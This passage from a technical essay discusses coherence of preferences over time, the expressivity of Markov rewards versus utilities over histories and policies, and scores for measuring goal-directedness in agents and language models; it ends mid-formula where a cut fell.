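Pitis compares ways for an agent whose preferences change to weigh its old preferences against its current ones. His agent gradually goes from wanting to play daily to wanting to play only occasionally. If its first-day preferences bind it forever, it plays once and then works every day, which is worth 3.20 by those preferences. If it always follows its current preferences, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by the same measure. If the influence of old preferences instead fades by a tenth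 each day, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. This compromise isn't coherent for any one of the agent's successive utility functions, but it isn't a foolish way to behave.

Ngo's objection about the past seems more serious. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The world may never contain enough information at any one moment to show whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can be lost or forged. A pianist who wants to play an entire piece doesn't want to play only the last note and falsely remember playing the rest. These goals are sensible, but a reward for momentary states can't express them unless the states contain traces of the past.

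He also objects that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to F is a little older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, she is in a new state, F′, so her choices no longer form a circle. Caring about such differences violates no axiom, though we ignore them in everyday life. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think she is being inconsistent, even though she now remembers having refused.

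The last two objections raise opposite problems about how much detail a state should include. A state that contains only the name of the city leaves out too much for the author and the pianist, but if a state is a complete description of the world, no state recurs. Ngo later doubted whether his definitions were useful, but the difficulty doesn't depend on them, because any test of coherence over time needs a rule for when two situations count as the same.

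### Adding memory to the state

The standard fix is to add to the state whatever information the goal depends on. The author's goal depends only on the year and a yes-or-no entry recording whether someone has read the book in every year so far. A reward of 1 in the final year if the entry is still "yes" expresses her goal exactly. After ten years, there are 1,024 possible records of which years had readers, but only one has readers in every year, so the other 1,023 can share a single state.

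The entry is part of the modeller's description of the world, and the author may not be able to see it. Likewise, the pianist wants to have played the whole piece, not just to remember playing it. If the reward depended on what the author and the pianist remember, they could earn it by deceiving themselves. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting a designer, who may observe more than the agent does, define the reward.

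Pitis's 2019 paper gives a rule for deciding how much memory to add. Two histories belong to the same state if they end in the same place and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after both. There may be infinitely many such states even if the world has only a few places.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a related rule for someone who decides how much to consume in each of a finite number of periods. Haskell merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

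- They end in the same physical state.
- Every plan for the future is equally good after both.
- They still meet these conditions after any identical next step.

For example, if people get less enjoyment from spending when they are used to luxury, a running measure of past spending could replace the full record. Haskell proves that, under his axioms, these merged histories are the coarsest states that still allow the agent's preferences to be evaluated step by step. Solving a Bellman equation over these states gives the best policy, provided the agent's options also depend only on the merged state. If a bank keeps a record of old debts that the agent no longer cares about, the state has to include them too.

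This makes the amount of memory a consequence of the agent's preferences instead of a guess by the modeller. But the modeller must first know those preferences, including how the agent compares the same future after different pasts. Haskell gives the example of comparing a plan followed after a traumatic history with the same plan followed after a happy one. Nobody can choose between two pasts, so no observed choice can reveal such a preference. The method finds the smallest sufficient memory for any preferences that satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't show whether an agent has those preferences.

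Adding memory to the state also weakens the test of coherence, and a single yes-or-no entry can be enough. Suppose the traveller's state records both her city and whether she has just got off a bus. A reward of 1 for having just got off a bus, and 0 otherwise, depends only on the state and isn't constant. The loop traveller maximises this reward, so she counts as coherent.

The same method works for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current city. If the state records the previous city and what the traveller did there, the reward for the current state can depend on whether she took the prescribed action one step earlier. This delay multiplies every total by γ, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Whether the loop traveller was coherent depended on whether rewards were for actions or for states, and one step of memory removes that difference. If the state records the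 entire past, every deterministic policy is coherent, as with a utility function over histories.

### Who decides which differences count

The verdict depends heavily on what the state contains, so it is informative only if the observer has a reason other than the behaviour being tested for describing the state that way.

Ngo considers defining states by only the features that people find important, so that the loop traveller counts as having returned to F despite her sunburn. But he notes that this definition would also have to leave out anything that extends over time, such as an unbroken series of readers, and that the coherence arguments do not support this restriction. He concludes that it would be better to ask whether an agent is goal-directed and to admit that the answer is partly subjective.

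The designer of a task can decide what matters in it and judge the system by that standard, but the system may distinguish states differently. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* leaves open what happens when the person who chooses the reward doesn't know how the agent represents states. A system that is consistent about its own distinctions could still look erratic to a designer who draws different ones.

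In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) looks to the agent's own thinking to decide what counts as a state. She describes a game of noughts and crosses between an expert and a beginner. The expert keeps track of the board and of who is ahead over many games, because players take more risks when they are winning. The beginner also watches for a wince on her opponent's face. An observer who records only the board would see the beginner make different moves in the same position, though she was in different states by her own reckoning because she included her opponent's expression.

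Aronowitz argues that the way people divide the world into states is part of what they value. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes she must keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks which of the two to have. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that some of Masha's former values survive in how she divides her options. If she is right, we can't first write down a neutral list of states and then find out what Masha values by watching her choose among them.

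Aronowitz also draws on Thoma's argument that revealed preference theory takes as given what the agent regards as her options. An observer can't learn this from her choices alone, and would have to ask her questions or study how she thinks. If the agent is a machine, the observer could examine its inputs and internal workings.

Such evidence can make some explanations of the loop traveller less plausible. Suppose she is a program that receives only the name of the current city and looks up an action on a list. She can't tell whether she has just got off a bus, so nothing in her mechanism corresponds to a reward for having done so. This doesn't refute the explanation that she wants bus rides, since the pianist also cares about something he may be unable to check. But the pianist can say what he wants, while the only evidence that she wants bus rides is that she keeps taking them.

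## Preferences over policies

A complete record of a journey leaves out what the traveller would have done in cities she never reached, and may leave out whether she tossed a coin before boarding. Someone who cares about these things has preferences over policies, which are rules of behaviour. A utility function over policies can express these preferences because it gives each policy its own number.

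A utility function over histories ranks policies too, but indirectly. A policy π and the transition probabilities determine a probability P(h | π) for each history h, and the policy's expected utility is

U(π) = Σ P(h | π) × u(h).

With a utility function over histories, a policy's expected utility is linear in the probabilities of those histories. If a policy leads to the histories of π₁ with probability p and to those of π₂ otherwise, its expected utility is p × U(π₁) + (1 − p) × U(π₂). A mixture of two policies therefore can't be better than both or worse than both. Two policies that produce the same probability distribution over histories must also have the same expected utility. A utility function over policies doesn't have to meet either restriction.

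### Two turns that have to match

A walker goes round a path with two junctions. At each junction she can take the left or the right fork, and both forks lead to the other junction. Her task is to choose a side and keep to it. Of the four deterministic policies that depend only on the junction, only "always left" and "always right" are acceptable.

No Markov reward makes these two policies optimal and the other two worse. Let r₁(L) be the reward for going left at the first junction, and so on. She starts at the first junction and alternates, so apart from a factor of 1/(1 − γ²), the four discounted totals are:

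- left at both: r₁(L) + γr₂(L)
- right at both: r₁(R) + γr₂(R)
- left at the first, right at the second: r₁(L) + γr₂(R)
- right at the first, left at the second: r₁(R) + γr₂(L)

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to the same number as the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest available total, the unacceptable ones must average that total. Neither can exceed it, so both must equal it, and all four policies are optimal.

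The same thing happens in any discounted Markov decision process. All optimal policies share one value function, and an action is optimal in a state if it attains the maximum in that state's Bellman equation, whatever the agent does elsewhere. If two policies are optimal, so is any policy that copies the first in some states and the second in the rest. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves this for rewards that depend only on the state. The number of optimal policies is therefore the product of the numbers of optimal actions in each state. With two optimal actions at each of two junctions, there are four optimal policies, but only two are acceptable in the walker's task.

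Turner also proves that if a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some reward at one discount factor, then at any other discount factor some reward, possibly a different one, has the same optimal set. Each state can also be given a fixed number so that the set consists of all policies that always choose an action maximizing the expected number of the next state. This helps explain why the same six bus-line policies passed the test for city rewards and the test for final cities, because with one step left, a utility function over final cities also just compares the next cities.

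When rewards are averaged over the long run, combining optimal policies can produce one that isn't optimal. Suppose there are two hotels, A and B, and a guest earns 1 each night she stays where she is and 0 each night she switches. "Stay in A, leave B" and "leave A, stay in B" both average 1 in the long run. Taking the action for A from the second policy and the action for B from the first gives "leave A, leave B", which averages 0. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that combinations stay optimal for average rewards if the process is unichain, which roughly means that each policy has the same long-run future wherever it starts. The hotels fail this condition because a guest who never switches stays in the hotel where she started.

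A utility function over histories easily expresses the walker's task. It gives 1 to every journey in which she takes the same side at both junctions and 0 to every other journey. This works because each journey passes both junctions.

Suppose instead that an official handles a single application, which is equally likely to come from either of two towns, and must treat the towns alike, either approving applications from both or refusing both. Her expected utility is the average of the utilities of her decisions for the two towns. As with the walker, if both acceptable policies are optimal, so are "approve only the first town" and "approve only the second". A utility function over policies can express the rule, but one over histories can't, because a history contains only one application, and whether she follows the rule also depends on how she would have decided an application from the other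 town.

### What a designer can ask for

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* studies a designer, Alice, who chooses a Markov reward to get an agent, Bob, to do what she wants. Her task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of histories of a fixed length, which may also leave gaps

For each form, the paper proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Some of these tasks still can't be expressed if Alice can choose the discount factor, and some can't even if she can choose how the world responds to Bob's actions.

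A task fails for an uninteresting reason if Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state Bob never reaches, since both policies then have the same value from the start. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by defining a preference between policies as a preference between the results the policies produce. The failure with matching turns is more serious. In a grid, for example, the task "always move in the same direction" accepts four policies, and no Markov reward ranks exactly these four above the rest.

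Alice can express more tasks if the acceptable policies needn't tie, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. Suppose the walker may do anything except go right at both junctions. Any reward that made the three acceptable policies optimal would make the fourth optimal too. But a reward of 1 for each left turn puts "right at both" last, which meets the looser requirement. Alice still can't express the task of keeping to one side, because the total rewards of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be higher.

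The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It first calculates how often, after discounting, each policy can expect to visit each state. A policy's value is a sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these numbers, so Alice's demands become linear equations and inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, they are:

1. All acceptable policies have the same value.
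2. Every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action has a value at least ε lower.

Linear programming, a standard method, then finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task. For the walker, each unacceptable policy is one change away from "left at both", so each must be worse than it by ε. The values of the two unacceptable policies must then add up to 2ε less than the values of the two acceptable ones. But the two sums are equal, so ε can't be positive.

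The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can be any real numbers. If Alice has to pick them from a finite list, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The algorithm can also search for one reward function that works in several worlds. Such a function may not exist even if the task can be expressed in each world separately, so Alice may need to know which world Bob will be working in.

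To see how common such failures are, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, as the argument about mixing would suggest.

They also tried a designed reward on a textbook grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire from a neighbouring square and rely on slips to make progress. A learning program trained on the designed reward soon found one of them. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. So a program can learn from a designed reward, but Alice had to know the acceptable policies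 before she could design it.

Using several rewards at once solves the problem of matching turns. Suppose one reward gives the walker 1 for going left at the first junction and subtracts 1/γ for going left at the second, and another reverses the signs. Of the four deterministic policies, only the two that turn the same way at both junctions have a discounted total of at least 0 on both rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a collection of Markov rewards that characterises it.

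### Several goals, risk and keeping a way back

As in Pitis's cliff example, a Markov reward can make the right policy optimal and still rank the others badly. Programs in complicated worlds rarely find the best policy, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, treat a task as a ranking of all policies, including random ones. They find that most tasks of three common kinds have no Markov reward that produces the right ranking.

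The first kind combines several goals. Suppose a courier company has one reward for deliveries and another for safety. It might:

- put safety first and use deliveries only to break ties
- judge each policy by whichever of its two totals is lower
- count how many of the two totals reach a target
- maximise deliveries among policies that reach a minimum level of safety

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a rule for combining totals only if the rule ranks policies by a weighted sum of them. All four of these rules fail this condition except in special cases, such as when one total is lower than the other for every policy. Giving safety a very large weight doesn't reproduce the first rule, because a small enough gain in safety would still be outweighed by a large gain in deliveries.

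Attitudes to risk are the second kind. An agent might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Using the square root of the total as the utility function gives this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. But if the agent already has 100, taking the 5 is worth √105, or about 10.25, while the gamble is worth about 10.27, so it should gamble. Its best choice therefore depends on what it has collected so far.

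Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can replace each history's total with its square root. If two rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable endless histories in the same order, then the totals under one are a rescaled and shifted version of the totals under the other. Exceptions can arise when many histories are impossible, for example in a world whose paths never merge. A utility function over histories, however, can assign each history the square root of its total.

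Their third kind of task, which they call *modal*, concerns what an agent could do. "Always be able to return to F" requires a traveller only to keep a way back, not to use it. If the company cancels the bus out of B, nobody can return from J or B, so a penalty for entering either city expresses the task. If it cancels the bus out of J instead, only J has no way back, and the penalties have to change. For any given timetable, some Markov reward ranks policies correctly, but no single reward does so for every timetable unless the task doesn't really depend on the timetable. A utility function over histories has the same limitation unless the history shows which buses are running.

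Someone who knows the timetable can work out the penalties by hand. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. They also argue that such tasks can be useful, because a simulation may make a dangerous place look safer than it is. A robot that avoids states from which it could quickly reach danger may then do better in the real world than one that avoids only the danger itself.

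### Fair coins, capped variance and varied behaviour

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of expected utility to judge what is good for a group. He argued that if one of two people must receive a benefit, tossing a fair coin can be better than giving it to either of them directly. The mother in Machina's example, who would rather toss a coin for the treat, has the same preference.

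If histories record only who gets the treat, expected utility can't rank a fair toss above both certain outcomes. A rule that judges a policy by the lower of the two children's totals can, if each child's total is their chance of getting the treat. If Abbie's chance is p, the other child's is 1 − p, and the lower of the two is greatest when p is one half.

Recording the toss removes the conflict, as before, but the record must also show that the coin was fair, because heads from a biased coin looks the same as heads from a fair one. If the mother decides at random and leaves no record of doing so, only a utility function over policies can express her preference.

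A cap on variance creates the opposite conflict. Suppose a fund prefers any plan whose payout has a variance of at most 4 to any plan with a higher variance. One plan pays 0 for certain and another pays 10 for certain, so both have a variance of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has a variance of 25, so the fund prefers either plan to the toss. No utility function over histories can represent this preference, because the toss's expected utility would be the average of the two plans' utilities and so couldn't be lower than both.

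It is doubtful whether anyone should want such a cap. Given a choice between the toss and the certain 0, the fund would take the 0, even though the toss never pays less and might pay 10. The square-root utility doesn't have this defect, because it never penalises a chance of getting more.

A demand for varied behaviour also concerns probabilities that a history doesn't record. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify what an agent should do, including "regularised" objectives, which subtract a penalty that depends on the agent's action probabilities. For example, suppose a traveller with one step to go earns 1 for staying in J and 0 for riding. If she stays with probability p, we subtract p² + (1 − p)², which is largest when she is certain to do one thing:

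| Chance of staying | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The only optimal policy is to stay with probability 3/4. As with the earlier coin tosses, no utility function over histories can make a random policy the only optimal one.

### The absent-minded driver

A random policy can also be better than every other policy for an agent that cares only about where it ends up. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein gave an example in 1997. A driver leaving a bar at night can take either of two motorway exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed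 the other.

His policy can't say "continue at the first exit and leave at the second", because he can't tell them apart. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The earlier argument that only a deterministic policy can be the sole optimum relied on the agent being able to tell its situations apart. The payoff is still linear in the probabilities of the three endings, but tossing a coin at each exit sometimes gets him home, which tossing once at the bar to choose between "always leave" and "always continue" never does.

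Piccione and Rubinstein studied what happens when the driver reconsiders his plan on the road. Suppose he planned to continue every time, which is his best deterministic policy. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the motel. He now wants to change his plan, even though he has learnt nothing unexpected, since he knew he would reach an exit. If he always reasons this way, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

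Randomising doesn't obviously remove the conflict. If he continues with probability 2/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he is at an exit, his probability that it is the first is 3/5. Suppose he thinks that whatever probability he now chooses will apply at both exits. Continuing with probability p then seems to be worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

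His expected payoff is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he wants to continue less often. Calculated from the bar, his expected payoff at p = 1/3 is only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver controls only the exit he is at and should take his behaviour at the other as given. If he leaves now, he expects 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. This is true only when the plan is to continue with probability 2/3. Their answer is convincing because changing his mind at one exit doesn't change what he did or will do at the other. It reconciles planning ahead with choosing step by step in this case, though not in every case.

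An agent using *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, always follows the policy that was best according to the probabilities it had before it observed anything. The driver therefore continues with probability 2/3 without having to work out which exit he is at.

In the same year, Vladimir Nesov devised a case where the two ways of choosing conflict. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. Someone who chooses step by step therefore refuses, while an updateless agent pays.

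The updateless agent resembles a resolute chooser, but it needn't have made a plan before the toss. Critics object that it gives weight to a result it knows did not happen. This is again the dispute about whether a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

In both cases the agent chooses a policy but doesn't value policies for their own sake. The driver wants to get home, and Nesov's player wants money. An observer who sees the player hand over $100 for nothing might conclude that she enjoys keeping to rules, even though she is maximising an ordinary utility function over money. To interpret a random or costly choice correctly, an observer has to know which situations the agent can tell apart and whether anyone is responding to its policy.

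### Why a utility over policies excludes nothing

Every agent is coherent over policies, because we can assign utility 1 to the policy it follows and 0 to all others. This function isn't constant as long as a second policy is available. Shah's construction did the same for deterministic policies using utilities over histories, but it didn't cover a traveller who secretly tossed a coin at every stop. She is coherent over policies because her randomized policy gets its own utility.

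The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms add no restriction, because an agent that chooses a policy gets that policy for certain and has nothing to average. We can't restore independence by letting the agent draw a policy at random and valuing the draw at the average of the possible results, because "draw one of these policies and follow it" is itself a policy, and the utility function can assign it any value. The mother's coin toss can therefore have a higher utility than giving the treat directly to either child.

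Numbers can't represent rankings of policies that contain cycles of strict preferences or preferential gaps. They usually also can't represent the ranking of a company that puts safety first and uses deliveries only to break ties, if it ranks random policies as well. Each level of safety would need its own separate stretch of the number line, and there are too many levels to fit. These limits don't exclude any behaviour, because we can give the highest number to whichever policy the company follows.

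Such a function is also unwieldy, since specifying it over twenty steps from F takes 2^1,048,575 numbers for the deterministic policies alone. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can, in general, optimise the most expressive of their 17 kinds of objective.

### The four outcome spaces compared

One outcome space contains another if its utility functions can produce every ranking of policies that the other's can. The space of policies contains the space of histories, because we can set each policy's utility to the expected utility of the histories it produces. Utility functions over histories can also produce every ranking that summed rewards can, because we can set each history's utility to its total reward.

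Those rewards can express utilities over final states if the state shows when the journey is about to end, since the reward can be 0 until then. Without discounting, the path-oblivious utilities that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe offer another way to express them, if the reward for a move can depend on the states before and after it.

Utility functions over histories can express every preference over policies only if each history records the agent's policy, much as a stamped card lets a final state record a whole history. If a history begins with a complete copy of the policy, its utility can depend on the whole policy, including any coin tosses and anything the agent would have done in other situations.

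| Utility attaches to | What it can express | Behaviour it rules out | When it can express as much as the row below |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final state | where to end up | on the bus line, always riding and never riding; no deterministic policy if paths never merge | the final state records enough to add up the rewards along the way |
| each state passed through, then added up | how much time to spend where, and with rewards for actions, any one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state | with rewards for cities only, always riding and never riding; with rewards for actions, policies that must remember the past to do best | the state records the whole past |
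| the whole history | any deterministic policy, matching turns on one journey, rules of conduct, the square root of a total | on the bus line, tossing an unrecorded coin at every stop | the history contains a copy of the policy, or the ranking of policies is already linear in the probabilities of histories |
| the policy | all of the above, as well as fair tosses, caps on variance, varied behaviour and equal treatment of cases that never both arise | none | there is no row below |

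## Measuring how coherent an agent is

An exact test of coherence can only pass or fail an agent, and an agent that makes occasional mistakes can easily get the wrong result. Suppose the settler, who rides from F and B and stays in J, does the opposite of what she intended one time in a hundred at every stop. She then fits a utility function over cities only if it gives F, J and B the same value, like a traveller who tosses a coin at every stop, so she fails. If utility attaches to whole histories, the test is too lenient, because every deterministic policy passes.

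Researchers have proposed scores that compare an agent's behaviour with chance or with its own behaviour on other attempts. These scores can distinguish the careless settler from the coin tosser, but they still depend on the choice of outcome space.

### Random rewards and random policies

One idea is to ask how many different rewards would make a policy optimal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of drawing a policy. In uniform policy sampling (UPS), we pick a random action for each state. In uniform reward sampling (URS), we pick a random reward between −1 and 1 for every transition and then take a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The score of a policy π is

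G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

A score above 1 means that the policy turns up more often among maximisers than among random policies.

On the bus line, each of the eight policies that depend only on the city has a probability of 1/8 under UPS. Suppose first that rewards also depend only on the city and that γ = 0.9. The settler's policy is then optimal for about 31.7% of random rewards, so its score is 0.317/0.125, or about 2.5. The policy of a traveller who rides from F but stays in both J and B is optimal for only 1.7% of them, because B has to be so little worse than J that the two rides back to J aren't worth taking. Her score is 0.13, although she and the settler both pass the exact test. Always riding and never riding both score 0.

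If each action can have its own reward, as in Xu and Rivera's basic definition, the loop traveller scores much higher. Always riding is optimal for about one in six random reward functions, which gives a score of 1.3. Never riding is optimal for fewer than one in 300, because leaving at least one of the cities for a better one usually earns more reward.

In larger worlds nobody can count rewards this way. Ten states with four actions each already allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies. Xu and Rivera get round this with Bayes' rule. Imagine tossing a coin and drawing a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. The probability of heads, given that the policy was π, is

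p = P(π | URS) / [P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS)],

and rearranging gives G(π) = p/(1 − p). With rewards for cities, p is 0.717 for the settler, which again yields 2.5. A classifier that has seen many policies of both kinds can estimate p for a new one without listing any rewards.

A variant, uniform sparsity sampling (USS), gives random rewards to only some of the transitions and zero, or nearly zero, to the rest. It is meant to favour policies that are optimal for simple goals, since a reward for one destination is simpler to describe than a separate reward for every step. Comparing USS with URS shows whether a policy looks like that of an agent pursuing a few things or many.

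Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 random worlds with ten states, four actions, no chance events and always the option of staying put. They computed optimal policies for a sparse reward in half of the worlds and assigned random policies to the other half. The best predictor of whether a policy was optimal or random was the number of *self-loops*, meaning states in which the policy stays put for good. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and passed through states with more exits. Xu and Rivera connect this with earlier findings that optimal policies tend to keep options open. The bus line suggests a simpler reason, which is that a policy that stays wherever it happens to be is rarely the best for any goal.

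The classifiers may have learned little beyond this clue. Xu and Rivera trained policies for a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger, then changed 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The altered policies no longer met Wentworth's proposed standard of being optimal for some goal in the distant future, but the classifiers rated them about as highly as the originals. Even changing every action made no difference as long as the taxi stood still in the same states as before. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence against their method, though they doubt that Wentworth's standard is the right one. Their classifiers also failed to distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones in the small worlds.

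They tried a looser version on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They trained one copy on every token (a word or part of a word) of school mathematics texts, and another on a single random token per text. They then trained a classifier on the copies' internal activity and tested it on models trained on a different set of problems. It ranked the one-token model as the most sparsely trained, followed by a ten-token model and a model trained on every token. This order is correct, but training on few tokens is only loosely analogous to having few goals, and the experiment did not check whether any of the models pursued a goal.

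Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals can be read from a network's internals at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the networks' weights could identify the task no better than chance. They think networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for it to leave a recognisable mark. Their experiment does not directly test Xu and Rivera's method, which uses activity instead of weights and compares copies of a single model.

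Xu and Rivera also describe a definition by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy that uses program length instead of random sampling. An agent scores highly if some goal and world model have a combined description much shorter than that of any policy that achieves the goal as well as the agent does. The settler in the network of 10,000 cities would score highly. No program can calculate this score in general.

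### Predicting an agent better than chance

Instead of asking how many goals fit an agent, one can ask how well a single goal predicts what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. They begin with a utility function and construct a range of imaginary agents that pursue it with more or less skill. For a single decision, such an agent takes action a with a probability proportional to

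exp(β × expected utility of a).

At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Among all agents with the same expected utility, it is the most random one, so it adds no assumptions about how the real agent makes mistakes. The score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P_β(action taken) − log(1/number of actions)],

where P_β is the imaginary agent's probability for the action that the real agent took. A score of 0 means that the utility function predicts no better than chance.

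In their example, a mouse smells whether some cheese is to its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best value of β gives predictions that match this rate, with an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since wanting to avoid cheese would be a goal too.

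If we don't know what an agent wants, we can search for the utility function with the highest score. Suppose our travellers have one step left, are equally likely to start in each city, and have utilities that depend only on where they end up. The best scores per decision are:

| Traveller | Best MEG for a utility over final cities |
|---|---|
| Settler | 0.69 |
| Settler who slips one time in a hundred | 0.63 |
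| Coin tosser | 0 |
| Loop traveller | 0 |

The careless settler now scores close to the perfect one. The loop traveller scores 0, although she is completely predictable. This is because any utility function that makes one of her rides more likely than chance makes another less likely, and the loss outweighs the gain.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent must reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four, found an optimal policy each time, and scored it both for the true reward and for the best reward that a small neural network could find:

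| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Doing well at an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it deliberately, because more policies do well at it by accident. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behaviour better than the true one. In principle, if the network can represent the true reward, the best score can't be lower than the score for that reward. It is lower in the first row, which shows that the search doesn't always find the best function.

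Mistakes can reduce the score sharply. A policy that took a random action one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the true reward, though the best score found was still 26.1. A likely reason is that MEG's imaginary agents make a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, while this policy is as likely to make one beside the cliff as anywhere else.

MEG can use final states, states along the way or any other variables that the observer chooses. If the variables include the agent's own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as with Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes. Leaving out a variable can lower the score. The courier who travels to whichever city her morning slip names can seem aimless if we record only the cities,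 but not if we also record the slips.

They also prove that if an agent's decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the agent's best score for the earlier variable is at least as high as for the later one. An observer therefore doesn't always have to wait for distant results. Someone whose choices reveal a goal for next week will also appear to have a goal for tomorrow, provided the description of tomorrow includes everything through which she can affect next week.

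Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to MEG:

- If there is no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so its behaviour can't show whether it does.
- The same behaviour may fit wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger.
- If two mice respond to each other, the calculation has to include what each expects of the other and soon becomes impractical.

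The first problem is less serious than it sounds. MEG is always 0 for a utility function that the agent can't affect, but MacDermott and colleagues read a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the agent has none. The other two problems do limit what we can learn from the score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe how well a model fits an agent, not an objective property of the agent. This is true of MEG, but the score still isn't arbitrary, because once an observer has specified the variables, no choice of utilities over final cities can raise the loop traveller's score above 0.

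Scores also depend on the situations the agent meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead the agent into different situations and receive very different scores. Because the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, an agent that scores 20 in one task may be pursuing a goal less strongly than one that scores 5 in another.

### Utilities fitted to a language model's answers

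Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair many times, in both orders, and recorded the share of answers in favour of each option.

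They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because the answers vary, the utility of outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

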